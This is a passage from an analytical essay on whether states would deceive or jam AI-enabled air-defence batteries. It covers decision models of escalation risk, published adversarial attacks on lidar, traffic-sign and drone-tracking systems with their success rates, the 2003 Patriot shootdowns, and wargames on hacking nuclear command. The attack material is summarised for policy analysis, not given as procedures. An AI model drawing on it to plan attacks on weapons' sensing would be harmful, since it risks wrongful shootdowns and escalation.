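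Kunertova accepts part of this objection. She writes that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. She adds that if a unit depends on AI to operate, a successful attack on that AI may justify a stronger response than a tit-for-tat cyber exchange. B's battery in automatic mode depends completely on its sensing. She also warns that losing a live picture of events in a crisis makes it harder to tell what happened and who was responsible.

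Supporters of the third view can reply that governments have shown restraint even after mistaken shootdowns killed hundreds of civilians. The shootdowns of the Iranian, Malaysian and Ukrainian airliners killed 290, 298 and 176 people, and none of the governments that lost citizens started a war over it. This may be the best evidence for the third view, because it shows how governments responded to actual deaths.

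But none of the three is known to have involved deception. If investigators found that A had sent false signals that made B's battery fire at an airliner, the passengers' governments would have A's deliberate act to punish as well as B's mistake. That might make them angrier with A but less angry with B, and nobody has tested which reaction would matter more.

The evidence is also mostly American. Kreps and Schneider surveyed Americans, Lin-Greenberg studied people with US military experience, and the workshop took place in Washington to advise NATO. An American government thinking of deceiving a Chinese or Iranian battery would need to know how Chinese or Iranian leaders would respond. Lin-Greenberg suggests running the games with players from other countries and with civilian officials. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that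 there is no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed states of similar strength, and therefore warns policymakers not to count on them as a way out of such a crisis.

States could also attack more often if they are confident that the other side will stay calm. Results from another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect no retaliation. In a later talk at Boston University, he warned that drones may also make confrontations more frequent, though usually less intense.

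The same could happen with interference. Suppose a cautious government believes each attack on a battery has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a serious escalation, and so makes only ten. If it is right, the chance of at least one serious escalation is about 5 per cent. A government that has read the reassuring studies puts the risk at 1 in 400 and makes 40 attacks. Even if the lower estimate is correct, its total risk is almost 10 per cent.

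## A simple model of the decision, and where the three views part

The two governments in that example differ only in how likely they think a serious escalation is. Whether an attack is worth making also depends on what it would gain, how bad the escalation would be and what happens if the attacker does nothing. A small model of the coastal battery case can combine these factors.

### Interfere or wait

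State A wants to fly past the battery unseen. If the interference works, A gains a benefit, *B* (in italics to distinguish it from State B). If it sets off a violent reaction, such as a wrongful shot or a counterattack, A suffers a loss, *L*. The chance of a violent reaction is *q*. If A leaves the battery alone, it suffers a different loss, *D*.

On average, interfering is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* and waiting is worth −*D*. A therefore does better by interfering when

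(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* > −*D*, or *q* < (*B* + *D*)/(*B* + *L*).

All the numbers here are illustrative. Let *B* be 10 and *L* be 200. In calm times A loses nothing by waiting, so the threshold is 10/210, or about 4.8 per cent. A should interfere only if it thinks a violent reaction is less likely than that. In a crisis, A expects to lose pilots or territory if it waits, and that loss might be 40. The threshold is then 50/210, or 23.8 per cent, so A will accept five times the risk even though interfering with the battery is no safer than before.

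Strategists made calculations like this early in the nuclear age. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) calculated a "critical risk" for each superpower, meaning the chance of an enemy nuclear attack at which striking first would look as good as waiting. In his version, waiting is the risky choice because the enemy may strike first.

Ellsberg used the idea to show how a sensible-looking move could backfire. Poorly protected American missiles in Europe would hardly worsen the outcome Moscow could expect from striking first. But they would leave Moscow much worse off if it waited and the Americans struck, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack would be enough for it to strike first.

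The owner of the coastal battery could make a similar mistake. Suppose it adds longer-range missiles, so A now expects to lose 250 if interference goes wrong. A also expects to lose 60 by waiting, because the new missiles threaten more of A's forces. The threshold rises from 23.8 to 26.9 per cent, so the new missiles make A slightly more willing to interfere.

### When A doesn't know the risk

A's specialists may be able to tell its leaders only that *q* lies within a range, say 1 to 30 per cent. Leaders who use the midpoint, 15.5 per cent, would wait in calm times and interfere in the crisis. Leaders who plan for the worst would use 30 per cent and wait in both.

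A could also bomb the battery. Suppose its planners are confident that bombing carries a 25 per cent risk of a violent reaction, with the same benefit and loss as before. The options compare as follows:

| | Value to A at the midpoint | Value to A in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Interfere | about −22.6 | −53 |
| Bomb | −42.5 | −42.5 |
| Wait in calm times | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in the crisis | −40 | −40 |

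In the crisis, leaders who use the midpoint should interfere even though they have little idea what the battery will do, because both alternatives look worse. Not knowing *q* does not by itself deter them. Schelling's point that a danger outside anyone's control can deter still holds, but the danger has to outweigh what leaders expect to lose by holding back.

Leaders who plan for the worst narrowly prefer to wait. If the loss from waiting were 45 instead of 40, they would bomb the battery. Fear of an unknown risk would lead them to accept a known risk that is higher than their own best guess of the risk from interference. The example favors bombing, since a real strike would probably kill some of the battery's crew and provoke a harsher response than jamming would. But it shows that caution about unfamiliar weapons can lead to more violence.

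### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike unknown odds even when they have no reason to think those odds are bad. Ellsberg gave the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, a year after his paper on critical risk. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

Most people Ellsberg asked didn't care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the urn with known contents. This is hard to explain with probabilities. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to believe the other urn holds fewer than 50 red balls. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they seem to believe the other holds fewer than 50 black ones. But an urn with 100 red and black balls can't hold fewer than 50 of each.

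Ellsberg admitted that he collected these answers under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". But many people stood by their choices after he explained the contradiction, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms those choices violated. Many would accept slightly worse odds, 49 winning balls in 100, to avoid the unknown urn.

He called the missing quality of information "ambiguity". It is high when evidence is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, and one of his examples was "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent". A battery that nobody has tried to deceive in a crisis is another good example.

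Ellsberg proposed a rule for how a cautious person might choose. Take the expected value of each option on your best estimate, and its expected value on the worst estimate you consider reasonable. Then average the two, giving the best estimate a weight *p* between 0 and 1 that reflects how far you trust it:

*p* × (value on the best estimate) + (1 − *p*) × (value in the worst case).

In the crisis, interference scores −22.6 on the best estimate and −53 in the worst case, while waiting scores −40. A's leaders should therefore interfere if *p*, the weight they give the best estimate rather than the worst case, is above about 0.43. Two governments with the same intelligence, weapons and goals could choose differently because one trusts its experts more.

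A minority of the people Ellsberg questioned preferred the unknown urn. Leaders with the same preference might focus on the hopeful end of the range. If *q* is only 1 per cent, interference is worth 7.9, so they would attack even in calm times.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave worst-case planning a mathematical basis. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as though they hold a set of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across that set. One condition is a dislike of uncertainty, which means that if two gambles are equally attractive, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either.

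But that set reflects what the person takes seriously, which may not match anything engineers have measured, so predictions about cautious leaders are fragile. If A's leaders thought that *q* could be no higher than 20 per cent, the worst case for interference would be −32, and even the worst-case planners would go ahead in the crisis. A disagreement among specialists about the top of the range could therefore determine whether A interferes.

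*Objective and Subjective Rationality* also uses a stricter test, calling a choice "objectively rational" only if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. In the crisis, neither interfering nor waiting passes, because interfering is better if the probability is below 23.8 per cent and worse if it is above. Interfering would pass against waiting only if the loss from waiting were at least 53. If the loss is smaller, reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree.

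### Waiting can be a gamble too

The model has so far assumed that A knows how much it will lose by waiting. In a crisis it may not, because the other side might be about to attack. Suppose A knows only that *D* lies between 10 and 70. The midpoint is still 40, but waiting could now be worth −70. Leaders who plan for the worst would prefer bombing to interfering, and interfering to waiting. Ambiguity aversion discourages A from attacking only if attacking is more ambiguous than waiting.

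Ben-Haim, in *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, makes this argument about war in general. He accepts that uncertainty deters, but thinks it can also destroy deterrence. A government might choose war even when peace looks better on the best available information, because the outcome of peace is harder to predict. His example is Israel's decision to start the war of June 1967, although he doesn't claim that Israeli leaders reasoned this way.

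He would have leaders decide how bad an outcome they could tolerate, rather than plan for the worst, and then choose the option that stays within that limit even if their estimates are badly wrong. If A's leaders could not accept an expected loss of more than 30, they would rule out waiting, because its expected loss is 40. Interference would stay within the limit as long as *q* was below about 19 per cent, so they would interfere, even though the worst case is worse than if they waited.

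This seems closer to how governments talk in a crisis, when they call some loss unacceptable and look for any way to avoid it. It is also a reason to doubt that a frightening worst case will always restrain them.

### When the exploit may expire

A can also lose its means of attack by waiting. Suppose talks have a 40 per cent chance of ending the crisis within a week with no loss to A. If they fail, A will face the same choice at the same midpoint risk.

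If A's exploit will still work next week, waiting for the talks is worth 0.6 × −22.6, or about −13.5, which is better than the −22.6 A expects from interfering today. If the exploit will be gone by then, waiting is worth 0.6 × −40, or −24, so A does slightly better by interfering now. A software update due at the weekend could therefore lead A to interfere instead of waiting for the talks.

A should still let the exploit expire in calm times, because at a risk of 15.5 per cent it expects to lose by interfering.

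Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, distinguish an exploit's persistence from its stealth. Persistence is the chance that the exploit will still work later if the attacker doesn't use it, and stealth is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does. High persistence is a reason to save an exploit for something important, while high stealth is a reason to use it now, since the attacker can probably use it again.

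In the model's simplest example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using an exploit halves its chance of surviving the year. If an unused exploit has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year, its owner should use it immediately, however low the stakes. If an unused exploit is certain to last, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 4. The owner should be more patient when enormous stakes are possible but rare. This applies to A, because an exploit would be worth far more in a war than during a routine patrol.

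A flaw that nobody has used may last much longer than Vignard's estimate suggests. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. If a battery's software is similar, A has less reason to hurry, but nobody outside the armed forces can check whether it is.

They also find that more effort to discover flaws should lead attackers to use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes. If the battery's owner starts a thorough security review during a crisis, the review may uncover A's exploit or prompt A to use it first.

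### What the model leaves out

The model treats *q* as a fixed property of the battery, but a crisis probably raises it. Crews are more nervous, the battery may be in automatic mode, and the government is more willing to believe that a raid has begun. If *q* were 3 per cent in calm times and 30 per cent in the crisis, A should interfere in calm times and wait in the crisis. The earlier figures imply the opposite, so treating *q* as fixed may be the model's most important weakness.

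The model also treats success and disaster as alternatives, although A's aircraft could get through while the battery shoots down an airliner. The passengers' deaths count in *L* only as far as A cares about them or expects to be punished for them. *L* is a single number, but a violent reaction could result in anything from a damaged drone to a war.

The owner of the battery makes no decisions in the model. In reality it can add sensors, change the engagement rules or offer talks, and it may do so because it expects interference. Axelrod and Iliev's model has the same gap. Ben-Haim adds that governments are rarely single decision-makers. A's air force may suffer most of the harm from waiting, while its diplomats would have to deal with a disaster.

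An attacker that wants to provoke the battery needs a different model, because it counts some violent reactions as a success.

Ellsberg thought a simple framework like his was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The invented numbers can't predict what a government will do, but they help show where the three views differ.

### Three cruxes

People who think states will hold back usually assume that *L* is large, that nobody can estimate *q* precisely, and that leaders fear the worst. People who expect attacks emphasise *D*, what a state loses by waiting. People who think the risk is overrated believe *L* is smaller than it looks.

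If *L* is 50 instead of 200, the threshold in calm times rises to 16.7 per cent, so leaders who use the midpoint will interfere even when they lose nothing by waiting. The claim that the danger is overrated therefore supports the prediction that states will attack.

Much of the argument depends on three questions, and the first is **whether A can estimate *q***. If tests and intelligence could narrow the range to 1–4 per cent, A could interfere both in calm times and in the crisis, whatever its attitude to ambiguity. If they narrowed it to 25–30 per cent, A would do better to wait in both situations.

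People may also think they have narrowed their uncertainty when they have not. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found flaws in how they judged uncertainty. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, but training can't supply missing facts about a particular battery. Friedman also notes that it is often hard to tell whether a national security decision succeeded, which makes it harder to learn whether the people who made it were too optimistic.

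The second crux is **how leaders act when they cannot estimate *q***. They might use a midpoint, plan for the worst, or decide on a loss they refuse to accept. They may not even get a clear account of how uncertain their advisers are. Ellsberg's *p* depends on how confident analysts are in a judgment, which Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish from how likely the judgment is to be true. They note that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define that confidence.

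Some evidence suggests that vague estimates make officials bolder. In survey experiments reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, when the estimates they received were numerical. This counts against the view that unknown risks deter, although a vague estimate is different from an adviser admitting that nobody knows. When the professionals had to quantify their own judgments, however, doing so made their overconfidence worse.

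The third crux is **whether law or agreement can change the payoffs**. At the midpoint in the crisis, A prefers interfering to waiting by about 17.5. A penalty larger than that would make A wait if it were certain to follow any interference. A penalty that applied only after a violent reaction would have to exceed about 113, because A expects to escape it more than four times in five. An agreement could also make waiting less harmful to A, for instance by limiting what either side may do near the coast. If the agreement cut *D* from 40 to below about 22.5, A would do better to leave the battery alone, even with no penalty.

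## Can an attacker forecast how the weapon and its government will react?

To estimate the chance of a violent reaction, A has to predict what the battery will do in the seconds after its sensing goes wrong and what B's government will do in the hours and days that follow. Engineers can help predict the battery's behavior because it follows rules, even if nobody outside B has read them. The government may be harder to predict because its leaders will be reacting to events they don't fully understand.

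### What A has to know about the battery

A's specialists may have studied one version of the software that labels tracks, but the battery runs whichever version B installed last. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that an AI system's performance can fall rapidly when conditions differ from its training data, even if a person would consider the differences irrelevant. Tuning a system for one place can also make it less reliable elsewhere. If B has tuned one battery for the coast and another for the mountains, the same false signal could affect them differently.

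The battery may also have other sensors. *Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a guide for policymakers, describes a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign but might still stop if its radar or laser sensor detects crossing traffic. Similarly, a camera might show an empty sky where B's radar reports a bomber. A would need to know whether B has such a camera and how much weight the software gives it.

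*SoK* (2025), a survey that traces attacks on self-driving cars from the sensor to the car's behaviour, shows how much the outcome depends on these details. Many of its examples involve lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. False signals can hide an object from the lidar and cause a collision, but only if the car gives the lidar more weight than its other sensors, the interference is continuous and the object is close. Other attacks on the lidar make the car drift or leave the road.

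B's battery won't fire at even a convincing false track unless the track meets B's engagement rule. B keeps the rule secret, and its commanders can change it quickly, which they are most likely to do in a crisis. A would also need to know what the battery does when its sensors fail or disagree. It might hold fire, hand control to the crew, switch to another radar or continue with the data it has. A would then have to guess whether the crew would notice the problem in time to abort.

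Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that it understands each of five things: the software, the other sensors, the engagement rule, the fallback and the crew. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it is right about all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Most mistakes would probably spoil the attack rather than cause a disaster, but A could not be sure in advance which ones would be disastrous.

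### Causing an error is easier than choosing the result

With full access to an AI model, an attacker can choose the error quite precisely. Lohn describes an ordinary image-recognition system that labelled a photograph of a university building as a castle, with 85.8 per cent confidence. After changes to the photograph that people would struggle to see, the system labelled the building as a triceratops, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The wrong label scored higher than the original, sensible one, so B's crew could not rely on a high confidence score as a sign that their system was working properly.

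But an attacker who wants a particular result also has to know what the rest of the weapon will do with the label its sensing system assigns, and nobody writes engagement rules for irrelevant labels such as "triceratops".

The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that it is hard to predict when and where an attack on an AI system could occur, because the conditions in which altered inputs fool these systems are usually unintuitive. Even if you could estimate that, he wrote, the system's exact response could still be hard to predict. People are easier to anticipate because we know roughly what kinds of mistakes they make. Researchers had already made an image classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle, an error that no ordinary deception would cause an intelligence officer to make.

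Danks thought that keeping people in or on the loop would help, since these tricks seldom fool humans, but only partly, because surveillance systems produce far more data than people can check. His evidence came mostly from image classifiers, game-playing programs and cars, so it gives good reason to expect surprises from a weapon but doesn't show how common they would be. He also worried about the stability of the defender's systems. An attacker who has studied those systems for years may predict them better than he could.

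The effects of blinding a sensor are usually easier to forecast than the effects of deceiving it. If A jams the radar with noise, A knows roughly what information the battery still has. To forecast the effect of creating a false aircraft, A has to predict whether it will get past the tracking software, the classifier and any comparison with other sensors.

*Banshee* (2026), which used sound to disturb the cameras that drones use to follow a target, seems to support this. In physical tests, the attack made the tracker switch to a different object 79.1 per cent of the time and disabled the tracking 95.5 per cent of the time. (The text calls both figures switching rates, but the table's caption distinguishes switching from disabling.)

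Even blinding can have effects the attacker didn't expect. For example, jamming can block an airliner's coded reply, leading the battery to label the airliner "unknown". Blinding may also make B's government harder to predict, because the crew will usually notice heavy jamming and report it, and the government may then have to decide what the jamming means while A's aircraft are still approaching.

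### Tests on cars and drones

Experiments on cars and drones give some idea of how well attacks work on unfamiliar systems. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes early tests that reused an existing lidar attack to try to create false obstacles in Baidu's self-driving software, without adapting the attack to that software. None of the attempts produced an obstacle.

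*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale in the United States. Only 2 of the 30 combinations it tried had any effect, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. By comparison, attacks designed for one academic model succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time when tried on others. Yet some attacks worked every time against one function of a particular system. An attacker who relied on the academic average would have been wrong about nearly every car, usually overestimating the attack's chance of success but occasionally underestimating it.

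An attack designed for one system seems more likely to work on another if the two are similar. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes altered road signs, each designed to fool one of four neural networks. The signs fooled their target network almost every time and a different network up to 74 per cent of the time. But signs designed for three of the networks worked poorly on the fourth, possibly because its architecture was different. An attacker that rehearses on a stand-in for an adversary's classifier may not know whether the two are similar enough for the attack to work on the real one.

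The most impressive results on moving vehicles come from a 2025 paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They interfered with the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h and hid a pedestrian from it at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was about 20 metres from the pedestrian, roughly its braking distance at that speed. Earlier tests on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h.

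Against a newer sensor with a form of signal authentication, the attack always worked beyond 40 metres but only about half the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even without interference, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of measurements at that range. It is therefore hard to say how much the attack contributed, and an attacker could easily credit it with failures that would have happened anyway.

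Sato and colleagues also found that creating false objects required much more knowledge of the sensor than hiding real ones. The attacker had to know the lidar's scanning pattern and where it was currently pointing, and newer sensors defeat this attack by randomising their timing. A false object can be dangerous even if it appears only briefly, since a car may brake at once, whereas an attacker hiding an object usually has to succeed for several consecutive frames.

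They then tried both attacks on a vehicle that was driving itself. At 5 km/h it hit an inflatable car it had failed to detect, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. In both cases the vehicle did what the researchers wanted. But they had picked a vehicle with openly available software and did not test a self-driving vehicle at high speed.

An attacker may not always need to know the software. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested an attack on three consumer drones without inside knowledge of how they tracked people. The attack could draw a drone towards the person it was following, and in demonstrations the researchers caught one drone in a net and crashed another. The attack in *Banshee* also worked without inside knowledge, changing the target of an industrial drone in flight in 60 per cent of attempts.

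The other 40 per cent of attempts would worry a military planner. In some, the drone lost its target, and in others it kept following the original one, often after switching briefly to something else. With a camera drone, these are all failed attacks, but if the drone were armed, the same results could mean that it chases a decoy, gives up or strikes the person it was sent to kill.

Some recent attacks work fairly reliably on products whose software the attackers have never seen, which suggests that attackers can sometimes predict how unfamiliar machines will react. But none of these experiments involved a weapon deciding whether to fire. A car can usually respond safely to a false obstacle by stopping, while an air-defense battery that stops firing may let a real missile through.

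### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, without any enemy interference, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

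Several failures combined. The Tornado's equipment for answering the coded radio query had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it seemed to the crew to be working normally. The inquiry also criticised the battery's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training. The battery had misclassified the aircraft, but Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that it was following its self-defence rules when it fired.

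FlightGlobal reported that the battery was also working without its normal communications because vital parts were still on their way to the Gulf. Reports call this "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean that the battery was cut off from other units, not that it fired by itself. According to Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a person still had to approve each shot, and the operator accepted the machine's mistake. To predict this shot, an Iraqi officer would have needed to know that the battery's radio equipment was late and that the Tornado had a fault its own crew had missed.

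On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. After the loss of the Tornado, Army commanders had put the batteries on standby to prevent automatic engagements. Then a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, possibly from other radars nearby. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare, but it was set to fire automatically, so this amounted to an order to fire. It launched an interceptor at the false missile, and the interceptor hit the jet. Scharre writes that Army investigators still did not know why.

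Of the Patriot cases, this one is closest to a perception attack, because stray signals created a false missile, as a deceiver would try to do. Even a deceiver would have had trouble predicting that the interceptor would hit a different aircraft.

The general danger was easier to foresee. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. According to Scharre, Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. An attacker with a good spy might therefore have learned that Patriots sometimes mistook friendly jets for enemies, but not when or where the next mistake would happen.

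Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000. They also account for 2 of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war, or 18 per cent. The first figure might reassure an attacker planning one flight past a battery. The second is more relevant if the attacker's plan is likely to make the battery fire at something, though 11 engagements are far too few for a reliable estimate.

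### Could B tell interference from a malfunction?

After a wrongful shot, B's investigators could compare the battery's software with a clean copy, look for strange signals in recordings and check what other sensors detected at the time. Jamming is often the easiest interference to confirm because other receivers nearby may pick it up too. A brief false signal aimed at one radar may leave much less evidence.

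Even the weapon's owner may never fully learn why it failed. The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and had access to American officers, engineers and the manufacturer, but it still found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" in the Patriot incidents. The coalition wanted those accidents explained, and the battery crews and aircrews were on the same side. B would have to investigate during a crisis, while A had strong reasons to mislead it.

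The 2010 stock-market "flash crash" was also hard to explain, although exchanges keep detailed records of every trade. Officials first blamed an unusually fast automated sale. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions that led to the crash. Independent researchers think several causes probably combined. If B's battery failed for several reasons, A's interference might be one of them but not enough to explain the shot.

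The evidence may also disappear before anyone looks for it. Danks pointed out that some sensors process data themselves and pass on only what seems unusual. If B's radar discards its original signals, investigators may have only the software's mistaken summary.

Officers who cannot wait for an investigation have to judge whether what their sensors show is plausible. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Common sense may not work as well against deliberate deception, because A would choose false aircraft that fitted what B already feared.

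### Whom would B blame?

In a crisis, B would probably suspect A whether or not A had done anything. Leys warns that a third party could feed an autonomous weapon false information to make it fire first. An armed group that wanted a war between A and B might try this, and A could then face retaliation for an attack it knew nothing about. B also has a reason to blame sabotage for its own bad software, since it would then look like a victim rather than a careless owner. A would deny interfering whether or not it had, so its denial would carry little weight.

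How leaders interpret a wrongful shot depends heavily on who fired it. After Britain lost the Tornado, Air Marshal Brian Burridge, who commanded the British forces, called it a sad moment but said they would carry on. Officials promised a review and did not suspend air operations. "We cannot afford a pause," an American general said (PBS, 2003). Britain knew its ally had not meant to kill its airmen. If a rival's battery had shot the jet down just before a war, British leaders would have had much less reason to assume a mistake.

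People under immediate threat may treat even an ally as an enemy. The day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired, destroying its radar but killing nobody. He had only moments to decide, and could have died if he had assumed the radar was friendly. One of B's pilots might react the same way to a false attack, long before anyone in the capital knew about it.

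B's reaction may therefore depend on someone A's analysts have never heard of. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. According to Leys, the submarine's officers thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, or that its officers could fire them without direct permission from Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch. Even an excellent forecast of what Soviet leaders wanted would have missed this danger.

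Deception is more dangerous if it reaches B's leaders, because they might mistake a false raid for the start of a nuclear attack, as in Acton's "misinterpreted warning". A would then have to forecast both whom B would blame and what B thought was coming next.

### What if B finds the same weakness elsewhere?

B's investigators might find that A's software, or the flaw that A exploited, was present in fifty other batteries. Scharre explains that identical machines can all fail in the same way at the same time, whereas different people in the same situation make different mistakes. Such a failure could leave B unable to defend its airspace, or make batteries across the country fire when they shouldn't.

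B could switch the batteries off, put their crews in control, or keep them running and hope that A would not attack again. It could also use its own missiles while it still trusted them, which is how Hoffman and Kim describe discovered tampering leading to deliberate escalation. A repair might take too long to help. Lohn notes that engineers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning the way they patch ordinary software.

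Even a cautious response could make the batteries harder to predict. Putting the Patriots on standby was also a precaution, and it did not prevent the second shootdown. If B changed its procedures after discovering A's interference, A could no longer rely on what it had learned from the first attack. B's crews would be using the new procedures under pressure, perhaps with little practice.

### How far study and rehearsal can help

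A patient attacker can learn a lot before a crisis. Its patrols can record how B's radar behaves, and its spies can look for manuals, maintenance reports and the results of exercises. Lohn suggests attackers might make educated guesses about the AI model on a spy drone or break into the company that designed it. Attackers who can observe enough of a model's inputs and outputs can also build a close copy to practise on.

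Captured equipment can be even more useful. In February 1942, British paratroopers raided a German radar station at Bruneval in France and brought back parts of a Würzburg radar, which helped British scientists work out how to counter it. B's battery would be harder to learn from, because its behaviour depends on software that B can change. But not every owner updates its weapons quickly, and an older battery with a narrow task and fixed rules may still behave much like the one A's engineers took apart.

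An attacker can also use rehearsal to estimate an upper limit on the risk. Suppose A captures a battery and tests its planned interference on it under realistic conditions. If the battery gets through about 60 independent trials without a wrongful shot, A can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of wrongful shots is below 4.8 per cent, the earlier model's threshold for calm times. About 300 clean trials would put the rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence. A wealthy state could probably afford this, especially if it could run many of the trials in an accurate simulator.

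This confidence applies only to the conditions A tested. Armed forces keep some radar settings secret for wartime, so A may never have seen the ones B would use in a crisis. A would also struggle to reproduce a frightened crew, a broken communications link or an airliner on an unusual route. If B installed new software the night before the attack, A might have to repeat its tests.

A can compensate for a poor forecast by limiting what could go wrong. It could interfere only when no airliner was within the battery's range, or cause a brief loss of radar coverage rather than make a false bomber appear on the radar. This would rule out some of the worst outcomes even if A couldn't predict what the battery would do, though the loss of the F/A-18 shows that a missile may hit something other than its intended target.

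### Which facts would settle the matter?

The clearest evidence on whether attackers can predict the weapon would come from tests in which specialists wrote down how they expected an unfamiliar battery to react, then interfered with it. The owner should be free to change the software and engagement rules between trials, as it would in a crisis. If the specialists were usually right, including about the rare cases in which the battery fired at the wrong target, the claim that attackers can't predict these weapons would be much weaker. If they predicted only that the battery would make some kind of mistake, restraint would look more sensible. Armed forces may already have run such tests in secret.

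Even a perfect forecast of the battery might not be enough. Let *f* be the chance that interference causes a wrongful shot, and *r* the chance that B's government counterattacks even though there was no such shot. The chance of a violent reaction is then

*q* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*r*.

Suppose tests have established that *f* is exactly 1 per cent, but A knows only that *r* is between 1 and 10 per cent in calm times. Then *q* is between about 2 and 11 per cent, a range that includes the 4.8 per cent threshold. In a crisis, *r* might be from 5 to 40 per cent, which would put *q* between about 6 and 41 per cent, a range that includes the 23.8 per cent threshold. In both cases, A would not know whether to interfere, even though it understood the battery almost perfectly.

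To narrow *r*, A would need to know how governments responded when they discovered interference with their weapons, especially in cases that never became public. It would also help to know how long they took to rule out a malfunction, and whether their leaders waited for the answer. If investigators usually need months but leaders decide within hours, B's response will depend more on what its leaders already believed about A than on what A did.

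## What players do in wargames

Governments rarely let outsiders watch their leaders make decisions in the first hours of a crisis, so researchers put people into invented crises and record what they do. Lin-Greenberg's games and the Atlantic Council workshop were mainly about how people would respond to an attack. In some other games, players can attack an adversary's command system or sensors and must decide whether to do so.

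### 115 teams and a nuclear exploit

Jacquelyn Schneider, who described the capability/vulnerability paradox, ran the largest of these games with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer of the US Naval War College. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) tested three predictions: that doubt about its own nuclear command might make a state strike first out of fear, that this doubt might instead make it hold back, and that trust in its hackers might make it more aggressive.

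Altogether, 580 people played in 115 teams. The sites included several American universities, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and locations in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of players were American, and 56 per cent called themselves senior professionals. Only 15 per cent claimed expertise in cyber operations and 16 per cent in nuclear matters.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State". In the first scenario, an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions.

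The organisers randomly gave each team an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command, a vulnerability in its own command, both or neither. The exploit had a high probability of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody knew how long the effect would last or how long the exploit would remain usable, and the neighbour might eventually trace the attack. The organisers described the vulnerability in almost the same words, with the sides reversed.

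| | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | about half that share | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | – | – | 28% | 0 |
| Neither | – | – | 28% | 0 |

Once the invasion had begun, most teams with an exploit used it. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without one still included a cyberattack on nuclear command in their plans. Players most often said they wanted to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered hacking less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

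Some teams held back, many to save the exploit for later and others because they feared nuclear retaliation. One team left the neighbour's command system alone "to avoid unintended effects", which is the caution the first view predicts. In the first scenario, teams with a vulnerability of their own were much less likely to attack, but this difference had disappeared by the second scenario.

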